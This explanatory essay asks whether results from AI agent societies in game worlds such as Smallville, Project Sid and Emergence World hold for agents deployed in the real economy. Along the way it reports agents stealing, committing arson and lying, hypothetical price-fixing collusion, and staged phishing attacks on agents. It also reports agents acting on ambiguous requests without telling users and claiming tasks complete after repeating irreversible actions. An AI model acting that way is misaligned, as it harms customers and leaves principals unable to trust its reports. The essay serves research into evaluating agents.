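# What agent societies in game worlds lack compared with agents deployed in the real economy

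## Agent societies in game worlds, agents in the real economy, and the question of transfer

An agent society is a group of AI agents that communicate with each other and act in a shared environment over a long period. Since 2023 researchers have built such societies in simulated towns and video games, run them for hours or weeks, and reported that the agents cooperate, vote on rules, steal from one another or gradually develop new habits. Over the same period companies have given agents real work, such as answering customers, writing software and running small shops. The question here is how far findings about the simulated societies also hold for agents that do real work.

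The main argument for studying simulated societies is that some problems may appear only over long periods. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, compare ordinary agent evaluations to exams, with one task, a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours. A working system may run for months beside agents that its operator does not control. The main counter-argument is that results from one setting may not hold in another. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) reports that group outcomes often depend on the agents' environment, including which messages reach whom, what the institutions allow, the order in which agents act, and who knows what. If that is right, replacing a designed environment with the real economy can change the outcome even when the agents stay the same.

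### How an agent works

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, and by itself it retains nothing from one exchange to the next. An agent here means an LLM that runs in a loop, keeps a memory and acts through tools. Tools are functions that the surrounding software lets the model call, for example to send a message, walk to the library or issue a refund. On each pass through the loop, the software puts what the agent can currently observe and some entries from its memory into the model's prompt. The model outputs an action, and the software carries it out and records what happened.

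A long run produces far more text than fits into one prompt, so the software has to choose which memories to include. The selection rule that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, published for their simulated town Smallville is still a good one to learn from. It gives every stored memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software multiplies a memory's recency score by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved it, so the score falls to about 89% of its original value after one game day and about 43% after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives the memory when the software first stores it (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush out). Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the present situation, which the software computes from numerical representations of the two texts. The software rescales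 all three scores to between 0 and 1, adds them with equal weight, and fills the prompt with the highest-scoring memories.

The software also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from the agent's latest 100 memories whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times per game day. It stores these conclusions and the agent's daily plans as new memories, so early conclusions become part of the evidence for later ones. This feedback can move an agent's behaviour far from where it started even if nobody changes its instructions.

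### Three game worlds

A game world is a simulated place whose state persists over time and whose designers set its rules, its resources and the actions open to the agents. Smallville's server records where every agent is, what it is doing and which object it is using. At each time step the server applies the agents' latest actions, updates the objects and sends every agent a description of what is near it. If one agent lights a stove at breakfast, the next agent to come in finds it burning.

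Smallville is the oldest of the three worlds that recur below. Park and colleagues put 25 agents in it, each with a one-paragraph biography, and ran them for two game days on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The run took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. The researchers planted two pieces of news, a Valentine's Day party and a candidacy for mayor, and interviewed the agents at the end to see which of them had heard. *Infected Smallville* (2025) adapts the town, again with 25 agents, to study how the threat of disease affects their social behaviour.

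*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the company Altera.AL, moved the idea into Minecraft, a commercial game about mining blocks and building with them. Its simulations had from 10 to more than 1,000 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the longer ones lasted four hours, or 12 days of game time. The 1,000-agent runs overloaded the game server, so the largest society Altera analysed had 500 agents, in a single run.

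The New York company Emergence AI created Emergence World in 2026. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of a town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four copies, every agent used the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. A second season began on 29 June 2026 and added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to JDN's 2026 interview with the company's chief executive, *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)*.

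### What agents do outside the experiment

Deployment here means agents acting on real accounts, goods, systems or people outside the experiment. A deployed agent acts for a principal, the person or firm that bears the consequences. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

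Groups of agents that work together are much less common. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, which the Russian business outlet Инк summarised, about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents. Use grew in customer support, IT and software development, where tasks repeat and mistakes do little harm. Companies have also tried agents as shopkeepers and as traders in markets, and some agents post on social platforms.

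Most business agents work under close human control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of deployed agents take fewer than ten steps before a human has to step in, and 47% take fewer than five. In 16 of its 20 case studies, people had set the sequence of work beforehand. One such agent always looks up insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that the survey covered 306 practitioners. These figures are from 2025, and agents may have been given more autonomy since. Even so, an agent that runs freely for 15 days in a game world differs from a typical business agent in that its world is artificial and nobody is checking its work.

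The closest real-world counterpart to a game-world society is probably the AI Village, a public project of the research initiative AI Digest. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how the Village grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight. The agents have their own virtual computers, a group chat and email, and they work for one to three weeks at a time on goals such as opening merchandise stores or reducing global poverty.

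### Five differences

The game worlds differ from deployments in five respects, none of them absolute.

Acts in a game world are reversible because whoever runs the simulation holds its entire state and can stop it, restore it or start again. Akkil and colleagues describe some votes in Emergence World as irreversible, since agents can vote to delete one another. That is accurate within the run, but nobody outside it has lost anything. Deployed agents make mistakes whose consequences are "costly or irreversible" (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). For example, a mistaken payment may clear, or a mistaken email may be sent.

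Designers also set the goals. In one group of Project Sid experiments, all 30 agents in a village started with the same instruction, to survive together and create an efficient village. A deployed agent works towards whatever its principal asked for, which may be vague, and deals with other agents whose principals want something else.

Agents in game worlds face no outside adversaries and no real-world law. Emergence World has a constitution that bans theft, violence and arson, and its operators can stage phishing attacks, but the operators write both the rules and the attacks. No stranger profits from a successful fraud, and no court or regulator will act if an agent breaks the ban.

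In a game world, designers decide which resources exist, what they cost and how agents can get them. When a Smallville agent makes an espresso, the software prompts a language model for the coffee machine's new state and records the output ("brewing coffee") as fact. A real café has to buy beans from a supplier who may deliver late or raise the price.

Game worlds also script what agents perceive. Smallville's server sends each agent whatever lies within a preset visual range, and the descriptions match the server's records. A deployed agent reads emails, web pages and documents that can be out of date, incomplete or written to mislead it. Emergence World is a partial exception, since its agents receive live New York weather and news and have some internet access.

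### When a finding transfers

External validity is the degree to which a study's findings transfer, meaning that they also hold in settings outside the study. Much of the writing on simulated societies uses the term to ask whether the agents behave as people would. *Emergence World* and the questions below compare agents with other agents, so behaving unlike people is not a problem in itself. The research on human likeness is still useful as a warning that agents can match a group's behavior without matching that of its individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) concludes that a model may reproduce the overall course of cooperation in a human group and still be inadequate for explaining why it happened or predicting what an intervention would do.

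Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named for. It comes before external validity, because we can't tell whether a result transfers without knowing what it measures. In Emergence World, "crime" is the number of times agents successfully used the tools for punching, stealing and arson. Akkil and colleagues call such measures imperfect proxies, but they also treat a high count as a sign of the underlying model's propensity for coercion, which is a strong inference to draw from counts of tool use. Project Sid seeded one society with 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, and counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster". This rule counts agents that mention the religion only to mock it, and it keeps counting converts who later abandon it.

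*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) provides a clearer example. Its agents appeared to settle on shared conventions without negotiating, but they had all seen the possible names in the same order. When the researchers gave each agent its own ordering, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. The shared order had evidently helped the agents coordinate. They did converge, but it was wrong to describe this as a convention formed without negotiation. The researchers thought of the test only after reading the transcripts.

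A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect others to follow, whether or not it is written down. Passing a law in a simulated town hall therefore creates a norm only if the agents then act on it, and Akkil and colleagues note that their count of new constitutional articles does not measure compliance. Drift is a gradual change in the behaviour of an agent or group over a long run, without a change of instructions. Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" more loosely. Much of their evidence for it compares a model's conduct in a town of mixed models with its conduct in a town of its own kind. Any difference there is an effect of the other agents present and need not involve change over time.

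### Four kinds of claim

How much evidence a finding needs depends on the claim it is used to support. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) similarly argues that an exploratory finding has to hold up under changes of prompt, random seed and model, that a claim about mechanism also needs checking against plausible alternative versions of the simulation, and that a policy claim needs even broader coverage and greater precision. For transfer, it helps to separate claims of existence, direction, ranking and rate. In an invented example, agents run competing bakeries in a simulated town, and some of them start charging the same high price.

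"Competing agents can fix prices" is an existence claim, so one run is enough to support it, provided the logs show that the bakers agreed on a price and that no instruction told them to. The claim carries over to deployment if nothing there makes the behaviour impossible. One run cannot support much more than an existence claim. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that small implementation choices can spread through repeated interaction and produce large group-level differences, so the outcome may reflect an arbitrary choice of prompt or character profile.

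The claim "private messaging makes price fixing more common" is about the direction of an effect. Testing it requires two sets of runs that differ only in whether the bakers can message each other privately, with several runs in each set. A town of ten bakers counts as one observation, because the bakers influence one another. For the claim to transfer, private messaging must also make price fixing more common where there are real customers and a competition authority, but the size of the effect can differ.

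"Bakers running on model A fix prices more often than bakers running on model B" is a ranking. A ranking needs more evidence than a claim about direction, although both are claims that one number is larger than another. An experimenter can switch messaging on and off and leave everything else alone, but two models differ in many ways at once, and any detail of the town, such as the wording of a tool description, may happen to suit one of them. A ranking has to hold across many prompts and several worlds before anyone should expect it to hold in a real shop. Akkil and colleagues ran each of their configurations several times, published figures from one representative run of each, and decline to make statistical claims about which model ranks above which.

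"Bakers on model A fix prices 30% of the time" is a claim about a rate. If it is based on 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, and that accounts only for random variation within the simulated town. The rate in deployment also depends on how often agents have the chance to collude and on who is watching. If the true figures in the town are 30% for model A and 10% for model B, and real bakeries show 3% and 1%, the ranking has transferred but the rates in the town were ten times too high. If real bakeries show 2% and 4%, the ranking has not transferred either, and the only finding that still holds is that agents can fix prices.

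## What game worlds leave out and how each omission changes behaviour

Leaving a condition out of a game world can change the size of an effect, which makes claims about rates unreliable. It can also reverse a comparison, which makes claims about direction and ranking unreliable too. For most of the five differences, researchers can write down what an agent stands to gain and lose with and without the missing condition, which helps them identify the dangerous omissions before running an experiment.

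### Losses that nobody can undo

Suppose an agent can save time by paying invoices without checking the supplier's bank details. This shortcut gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses L with probability 0.01, so its expected value is 0.99 − 0.01L, which is positive when L is below 99. If the designers of a game world cap the loss at 10, each shortcut is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. An agent that always takes it will, on average, finish ahead of one that always checks, which gains and loses nothing. If the loss in a deployment is 1,000, the shortcut is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the agent that always checks finishes ahead on average, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

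Experience corrects this kind of mistake slowly. If the shortcut causes a loss 1% of the time, the chance of taking it 100 times without a loss is about 37% (0.99^100), so more than a third of firms that tried out such an agent 100 times would see only gains. With 95% confidence, 100 attempts without a loss show only that losses occur less than about 3% of the time. That is good enough when L is 10, because the shortcut is then profitable at any loss probability below 1 in 11. When L is 1,000, the probability must be below 1 in 1,001, which takes about 3,000 attempts without a loss to establish. A town of ten agents is unlikely to produce 3,000 examples of one decision.

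Akkil and colleagues limited the damage agents can do in Emergence World. The theft tool takes at most 10 credits, and an arson attack closes a building for four hours. Ten credits matter inside the town, where every agent starts with three and needs credits to recharge the energy that keeps it alive. But the designers fixed the worst outcome in advance, which someone who gives an agent access to a payment system can't do.

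*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: there is a full record of that state, the person or firm responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The operator of a closed game world always meets all three. If a firm's agent has emailed a price list to a competitor, even a perfect backup of the firm's mailbox will not help, because the competitor has read the list.

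Undoing an action can also do damage when other people are working in the same place. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a file, in 48 trials with made-up text files. Writing back the saved copy restored the original exactly but erased whatever a colleague had added after the agent's edit. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. Restoring a saved state of a game world avoids this problem because everyone in the world goes back together.

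*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, sorts actions by the cost of reversing them. Some have an exact inverse, others allow only compensation at a cost, and the rest have no remedy. The paper argues that once an agent has taken an action without an exact inverse, a better model or prompt can't remove the cost, and only different tools can lower it in future. So the same agent can be much more dangerous at one company than at another, for example if only the second company's email tool holds every message for ten minutes before sending it. A game-world run doesn't measure that part of the risk.

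It is less clear how reversibility affects agents' conduct than how it affects the damage they do. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations fitted the name. In one version, run on 13 older models, the tool's description said the action was reversible, and a second tool could restore the record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often in this version. Twelve of the 13 acted when the search reported a second match, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. If this holds generally, agents will be bolder in a game world where they can see that mistakes can be undone, and a run there will overstate how much risk the same agents take with real accounts.

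But agents may not notice whether an action is reversible unless somebody tells them. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found that, after a fault left it unclear whether an action had gone through, agents were no more careful about repeating irreversible actions, such as sending an email or posting a comment, than about repeating others. In 1,279 episodes the agent carried out at least one action twice. In 90% of these it reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. Weak models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the paper's tests of possible remedies used four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The two papers suggest that agents respond to a label that says "reversible" but are poor at working out reversibility for themselves. If a game world tells agents what is at stake, they will probably be bolder than deployed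 agents. If it doesn't, they may behave much as deployed agents do, but the game world will still understate the harm.

Irreversible acts appear to be rare in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of about a million tool calls by customers' agents appeared irreversible, and that 80% of all the calls came from agents with some kind of safeguard. Claude did the classification, the data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a week would take about eight irreversible actions. The rarity of such acts also makes it harder to learn from experience, because long clean records become more common.

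Emergence World partly makes up for this with permanent death. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero or when the others vote to delete it, so agents can suffer a permanent loss, which they could not in Smallville. But the prompt warns every agent, in capital letters, that it will die if its energy runs out, whereas a forged invoice in the real economy comes with no such warning. An agent's death also harms no customer or employer. Agents can vote to add rules, tools or residents too, but most of these decisions are not permanent, because a later vote can change the rules again.

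### Identities that cost nothing

Cooperation between self-interested parties usually depends on the prospect of meeting again. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two traders each choose to deal honestly or cheat in every round. If both are honest, each earns R = 3. If both cheat, each earns P = 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns T = 5 and the honest trader earns S = 0. In a single round, cheating earns more whatever the other trader does.

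Let d, the discount factor, be the weight a trader gives to the next round relative to the present one. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round, in which case the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − d). Suppose each trader is honest until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. An honest trader earns 3 + 3d + 3d² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A trader who cheats now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

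d/(1 − d) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 2/2 = 1,

so d has to be at least 0.5. The right-hand side is the one-off gain from cheating divided by the loss in each later round.

Now suppose that a cheat escapes punishment with probability e, either by coming back under a new name or by moving on to partners who haven't heard about it, and goes on earning 3 a round. The expected loss in each later round shrinks to (1 − e)(R − P), and the condition becomes

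d/(1 − d) ≥ (T − R)/((1 − e)(R − P)).

With these payoffs that simplifies to d ≥ 1/(2 − e).

| Probability of escape (e) | Smallest d at which honesty pays | Expected number of rounds at that d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 | none below 1 | no finite number |

Emergence World is close to the top row. The same ten agents live together for the whole run, and they can read in the theft tool's description that the victim and everyone nearby will know who did it. Under the town's constitution, agents remain responsible for their actions after renaming or redefining themselves. Traders there who expect to meet five times (d = 0.8) have good reason to be honest, and still would if half of all cheats escaped, but not if 90% did. Cooperation in the town is therefore evidence about agents under very favourable conditions. Theft is harder to dismiss, since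 an agent that steals when others are sure to find out has little reason to stop where theft goes undetected.

All of this assumes that agents respond to incentives. A language model may deal honestly because its training made it polite. If so, it will be honest at any value of e, and the calculation will predict its behaviour poorly, though it will still predict well how people who deploy agents to cheat will behave.

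In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick model how free name changes affect cooperation across a society. A large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, and anyone can look up the full record of any name. After every round, a fixed fraction of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. If names are fixed, players can sustain almost complete cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, that rule stops working because a cheat can return as a newcomer and be fully trusted again.

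If players responded to any cheating by cheating everyone for ever, they could also sustain full cooperation in a society that never makes mistakes, but one slip or one malicious player would end it for good. The alternative is to make a new name unattractive. Established players cheat newcomers part of the time and newcomers put up with it, so cheats gain nothing from starting again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". It lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players replaced every round. The payoff is 0.95 if that share is 10% and 0.86 if it is 25%. They prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population with occasional mistakes. Honest newcomers bear most of the loss.

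The proof covers turnover below 30% a round. Turnover among deployed agents could be higher, since a firm can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon and shut them down that evening. In Emergence World, almost no new residents arrive, because they can join only if 70% of the town votes for them. A run there can't show how agents treat strangers without a record, and meetings with such strangers may be the most common kind in an open market.

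Friedman and Resnick also consider remedies. An entry fee makes new names expensive, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheaters keeps poorer participants out. A bond that cheaters forfeit needs an authority to decide who has cheated. They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per marketplace. An intermediary can issue it cryptographically without learning which identifier belongs to whom. With such identifiers the payoff goes back up to 1. For agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal, because a principal could get around a limit of one per agent by copying the agent for free.

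### Strangers, courts and who pays

Outsiders also choose whom to attack. If ten agents would each fall for a certain fraudulent message 5% of the time, independently of one another, the group's average is 5%, but a fraudster who writes to all ten has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of fooling at least one. He then concentrates on the agent that paid, drops the messages that failed and improves the ones that nearly worked. Emergence World's operators can stage phishing attacks, but nobody depends on them for income, so nobody keeps trying. Staged attacks can show that an agent is vulnerable, but they will probably underestimate how often real attacks would succeed.

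Agents can punish one another directly, but a court can't fine an agent that breaks the law, because the agent owns nothing. The court has to turn to the principal instead. Suppose an agent can win a sale worth 100 to its firm by lying to a customer, with a 20% chance of discovery and a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is 200, so the firm would rather lose the sale. An agent instructed only to maximise sales ignores the penalty and lies. If the agent gives the firm's legal losses a weight of w between 0 and 1, it lies whenever 100 is more than 200w, that is, when w is below one half.

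Liability therefore deters the agent only if the firm responds by rewriting the instructions, removing the tool or checking messages before they go out. The firm will do this only if it notices the problem and has something to lose. If the firm in the example owns only 300 that a court could seize, its expected penalty is 60 and the lie becomes profitable for the firm as well. A firm that can close and reopen under another name can escape the consequences, like the cheat with a new identity.

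Game worlds distort misconduct in both directions. They have no courts outside the town, so they probably overstate misconduct by agents whose principals have a reputation and money at stake. But they also punish the offender directly, through the loss of friends, credits or its existence. If an agent behaves well in the town because it fears deletion, that doesn't show how it will behave when its firm bears the penalty instead.

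### Instructions from several principals

The designers of a game world usually write one set of goals for everyone, and those goals shape the society that develops. *Project Sid* ran Minecraft villages of 30 GPT-4o agents that differed only in their starting goal, with three 20-minute runs for each goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages whose goal was to build a martial society, and curators and collectors only in those whose goal was to build an artistic one. The agents chose these roles themselves, but one sentence in the prompt had already narrowed the range.

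Deployed agents receive their goals from different people, who may want incompatible things. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date for different users. One assistant might give way in return for a payment that it can spend on another of its user's requests. Whether this cooperation is good depends on whether that user would have agreed to the trade.

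The example shows that "cooperation" is ambiguous. In a game world, agents that share information and avoid conflict count as cooperative. Between agents with different principals, the same behaviour can be a failure. If a buyer would pay up to 120 for something the seller would let go for 80, and the buyer's agent reveals the 120, the buyer will probably end up paying close to that. Bakers' agents that agree on a high price are also cooperating, at their customers' expense. We cannot tell from a high cooperation score in a simulated town whether an agent would put its principal first when another agent asks for a favour.

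Instructions can also be incomplete. A request to cancel "the" reservation for Sophia Silva makes sense only if there is exactly one. Zhao and colleagues propose that in such cases an agent may act if it has seen that the assumption holds, if the user has settled the question, or if it tells the user about the doubt while there is still time to undo the act. They draw in part on American agency law, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. Their rule can also be justified by comparing expected losses. If two reservations are equally likely to be the right one, a wrong cancellation loses 300, and a question takes up time worth 2 to the user, then acting at once has an expected loss of 150, compared with 2 for asking.

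Agents in a game world have no principal to ask for clarification. Akkil and colleagues' prompt also tells agents to favour action and warns that they lose energy faster through empty talk. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the model asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Agents in a town without principals can't do this, so they will look more decisive than the same models in a well-run deployment. We also learn nothing about whether they would ask at the right moments.

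A principal who steps in also limits drift. In a crude model where every action nudges an agent's behaviour by one unit in a random direction, the typical distance from the starting point is the square root of the number of actions, or about 32 units after 1,000 actions. If a person puts the agent back on course every ten actions, the distance rarely gets much beyond three units. Real drift can be faster because early conclusions feed into later ones. The correction also has to reach the agent's stored memories, or the old habits will come back with the next retrieval. Still, a 15-day run without supervision is likely to overstate drift in deployments with frequent human checks, and is a fairer model of agents that nobody watches.

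### Prices, credit and the option to leave

In Minecraft, the recipe for an iron pickaxe stays the same no matter how many agents want one. In Emergence World, energy runs down constantly, and agents can get credits only through grants that residents vote to award, or as gifts or thefts from one another. These rules give researchers a stable economy to observe, but they leave out new competitors, lenders and the possibility of leaving, all of which discipline agents in a real economy.

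New competitors matter most for collusion. Suppose ten bakers pay $2 to make a loaf, agree to charge $4 and sell 100 loaves a day each. An eleventh baker who charges $3.50 and captures only a fifth of the trade sells 200 loaves and earns $300 a day before rent. If rent is below that, the agreement attracts a competitor who will break it. In a simulated town with ten bakeries and no way to open another, only the members can undercut the agreed price. A run can therefore show that agents are able to fix prices, but it will tend to exaggerate how long the high price lasts.

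Being able to leave helps both cheats and their victims. A cheat who can move to another market is more likely to escape, so by the earlier calculation cooperation is harder to sustain. A customer of a dishonest shop can go elsewhere, and an employee with another offer need not put up with abuse, but an agent in a town of ten has to live beside the one that robbed it. I see no general way to tell which effect is bigger. The lack of exit probably makes game worlds look worse than an open economy on theft and intimidation, and better on voluntary cooperation.

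Without lenders, an agent that expects to win five credits in the next grant round but has none today may die before the round takes place. Theft then looks like a way to survive, so shortages of this kind probably increase it. With a loan of one credit at 20% interest, the agent would live and pay back 1.2 credits. Agents in Emergence World can give each other credits, so informal loans are possible, but no court or credit record backs the promise to repay.

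Fixed rules also hide a danger specific to lending, that one party's failure becomes another's loss. Tomašev and colleagues discuss such chains of losses in terms of permeability, the extent to which events inside an agent economy affect the economy outside and vice versa. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse of share prices. No such crash can happen in a world where designers set the prices, so game worlds understate the risk that many individually sensible agents bring down a market together. Tomašev and colleagues also hold that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because its value comes from dealings with people and ordinary businesses.

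### What the agent can observe

At the start of every turn, Emergence World's software tells each agent the time, its location, its energy level, its credit balance and the whereabouts of the other residents. This information is correct because it comes from the same database that runs the world. Agents may lie to one another in conversation, but Akkil and colleagues note that no tool can alter the credit ledger. Agents can also mislead themselves. *Project Sid* gives the hypothetical example of a villager that claims to be eating a bagel when it isn't, and then wrongly concludes that it no longer needs to find food. Altera built a module to catch such errors by comparing the result an agent expected with the result it observed, which works because the game's observations are true. Agents with the module collected more kinds of items than agents without it.

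Zhao and colleagues tested how models act when their observations are true but incomplete. They wrote 16 requests of the Sophia Silva type, varied what the search tool returned, and ran each model 80 times per version. The prompt stated only the model's role, and the model could not undo the action. The table shows how often the agent acted.

| What the search returned | 36 older models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
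|---|---|---|
| One record, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two exist, only the first appears | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two exist, the first appears with a note that others may match | 79% (35 models) | 3–14% |
| Two exist, one appears with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two exist, both appear | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were far more careful when something hinted at a second record, but otherwise acted as if there were only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that a better model can't solve this. If everything an agent may look up is the same whether there is one record or two, then before it asks a question it must act equally often in both cases. By the same reasoning, if a forged invoice and a genuine one look identical through every tool the agent has, it will pay both equally often unless it asks someone.

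Zhao and colleagues tested ambiguity in a realistic task by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode to a standard retail benchmark. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, older models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also asked for the street, the completion rate returned nearly to its level with one customer, provided the user knew the street and told the truth. Because agents in game worlds receive complete and correct reports, results from those worlds will tend to overstate competence and understate accidental harm. They could also make agents look more malicious than they are, because the accidents are missing and most of the remaining harm is deliberate.

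Live news and weather only partly fill this gap. They bring in events that the operators did not write, and some news may be wrong. But nobody writes a weather report to obtain an agent's credits, and agents don't face the consequences of their mistakes through these feeds. The residents still earn credits by winning votes in the town, regardless of the news. Internet access could expose agents to misleading pages, though Akkil and colleagues restrict it to a sandbox.

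### The argument that abstraction isolates causes

Defenders of game worlds can reply that the omissions are the point, because a researcher who wants to know what causes cooperation has to hold everything else constant, which no real economy allows. Friedman and Resnick make a version of this argument for the prisoner's dilemma. They admit that health forums and auction sites are more complicated, but use the game because it puts the choice between selfish and cooperative behaviour "in stark relief". Their result supports this choice. By changing one assumption, from fixed names to names that players can change freely, they calculated exactly how much cooperation is lost, which no study of a real auction site could have done.

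Project Sid's tax experiment shows the advantage of a simulation, where researchers can hold a law fixed for comparison. It had 25 villagers who were to pay 20% of their possessions into a common chest, three influencers who argued for or against taxes, and an election manager who turned the villagers' comments into amendments. In a run with anti-tax influencers, the villagers voted the rate down to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell from 20% to 9%. When the researchers froze the law and let the arguments continue, payments did not change. Four runs of each version gave similar results. So the change in the law lowered payments and the arguments alone did not, which would be hard to establish in a real town.

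But this kind of control isolates only the cause that the researcher varies. The omitted conditions stay at zero, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if they were present. Sometimes that does no harm. Real taxpayers gain from hiding income, which Altera's villagers had little reason to do, but a lower tax rate would presumably still lower payments, so the direction of the finding is likely to carry over even though the 9% is not. In other cases the missing condition changes the result. At d = 0.8, the threat of punishment keeps traders honest when nobody can escape it, but not when 90% can. The invoice shortcut is worth taking when the loss is 10 but ruinous when it is 1,000, so even a flawless controlled trial that used only small losses could lead a researcher to recommend the wrong agent.

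A sealed test also lets agents fail without hurting anyone outside it. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents for high-risk sectors may have to go through one before they deal with the public. Failing under favourable conditions, with known identities and correct information, is a good reason to keep an agent away from customers, but passing doesn't show how it would behave under harder ones. Some failures also need closer examination, because they may have been provoked by a setting where losses matter little and agents have no credit or exit.

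The defence also works less well when the world is complex. Emergence World combines more than 120 tools and live feeds with residents who react to one another throughout the run. Akkil and colleagues say that, with the feeds on, they can't cleanly attribute long-run behaviour to any single feedback loop inside the town. They can switch the feeds off, and their main comparison varies only the model. But the five conditions that separate the town from a deployment are the same in all of its runs, so the comparison can't show the effect of any of them. To measure those effects, researchers would have to run pairs of towns that differ in one condition, for example one where a thief is always recognised and one where it can return the next day under a new name.

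## What agents did when left to run in game worlds

Most reports from game worlds are observational. Researchers build a town, fill it with agents, let it run and count what happens. This works well for finding out what agents can do, but not why they did it. In a town that runs for days, the prompts, rules, news and other residents all influence an agent at once, and researchers rarely have the resources to run enough towns to separate these influences.

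### Taxes and religion in Minecraft

Project Sid's tax experiment is a partial exception, since Altera let the law change in one version and froze it in another. Payments dropped only where the law changed, to about the level it then required. So GPT-4o agents do follow a written rule and adjust when it changes, at least where breaking it gains them little. It is less clear whether the tax had become a norm, because a norm also involves expecting others to pay, and the contents of a chest can't show what the villagers expected of one another. Altera also supplied the tax, the chest, the campaigners and the procedure for amendments, so the villagers chose only the tax rate.

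The evidence on the spread of culture is weaker. Altera never removed anyone from its count of converts to Pastafarianism, so the total could not fall even if interest was fading. The single run does support the claim that agents can pass an idea on to others whose instructions never mentioned it. It doesn't show how far a religion would spread without 20 full-time missionaries.

### Five towns with the same rules

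Emergence World ran for much longer and gave its agents more freedom. Akkil and colleagues gave every town the same ten roles, including a scientist, a risk researcher, a resource strategist and a conflict mediator. Each agent had four needs, scored from 0 to 100: knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. Energy mattered most. Agents bought it with credits, which they earned mainly through a contest held every few days in which they judged one another's achievements.

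Akkil and colleagues published the outcomes in their paper and the crime totals in the blog post announcing the study.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes (blog post) | New constitutional articles | Lies confirmed from the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
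| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The Gemini town had by far the most crime and lost no residents, while the GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes and died out. Its residents didn't do what was needed to earn energy. They cast no votes and published 12 posts, compared with 249 in the Claude town. This looks like incompetence at the game, so the low crime count isn't evidence of good character.

The crime totals also depend on how long a town lasted. The Gemini town had 683 crimes in 15 days and the Grok town had 183 in the four days before it ended, or about 46 a day in each. As a share of all actions, Gemini agents committed offences slightly more often than Grok agents (5.3% against 4.6%).

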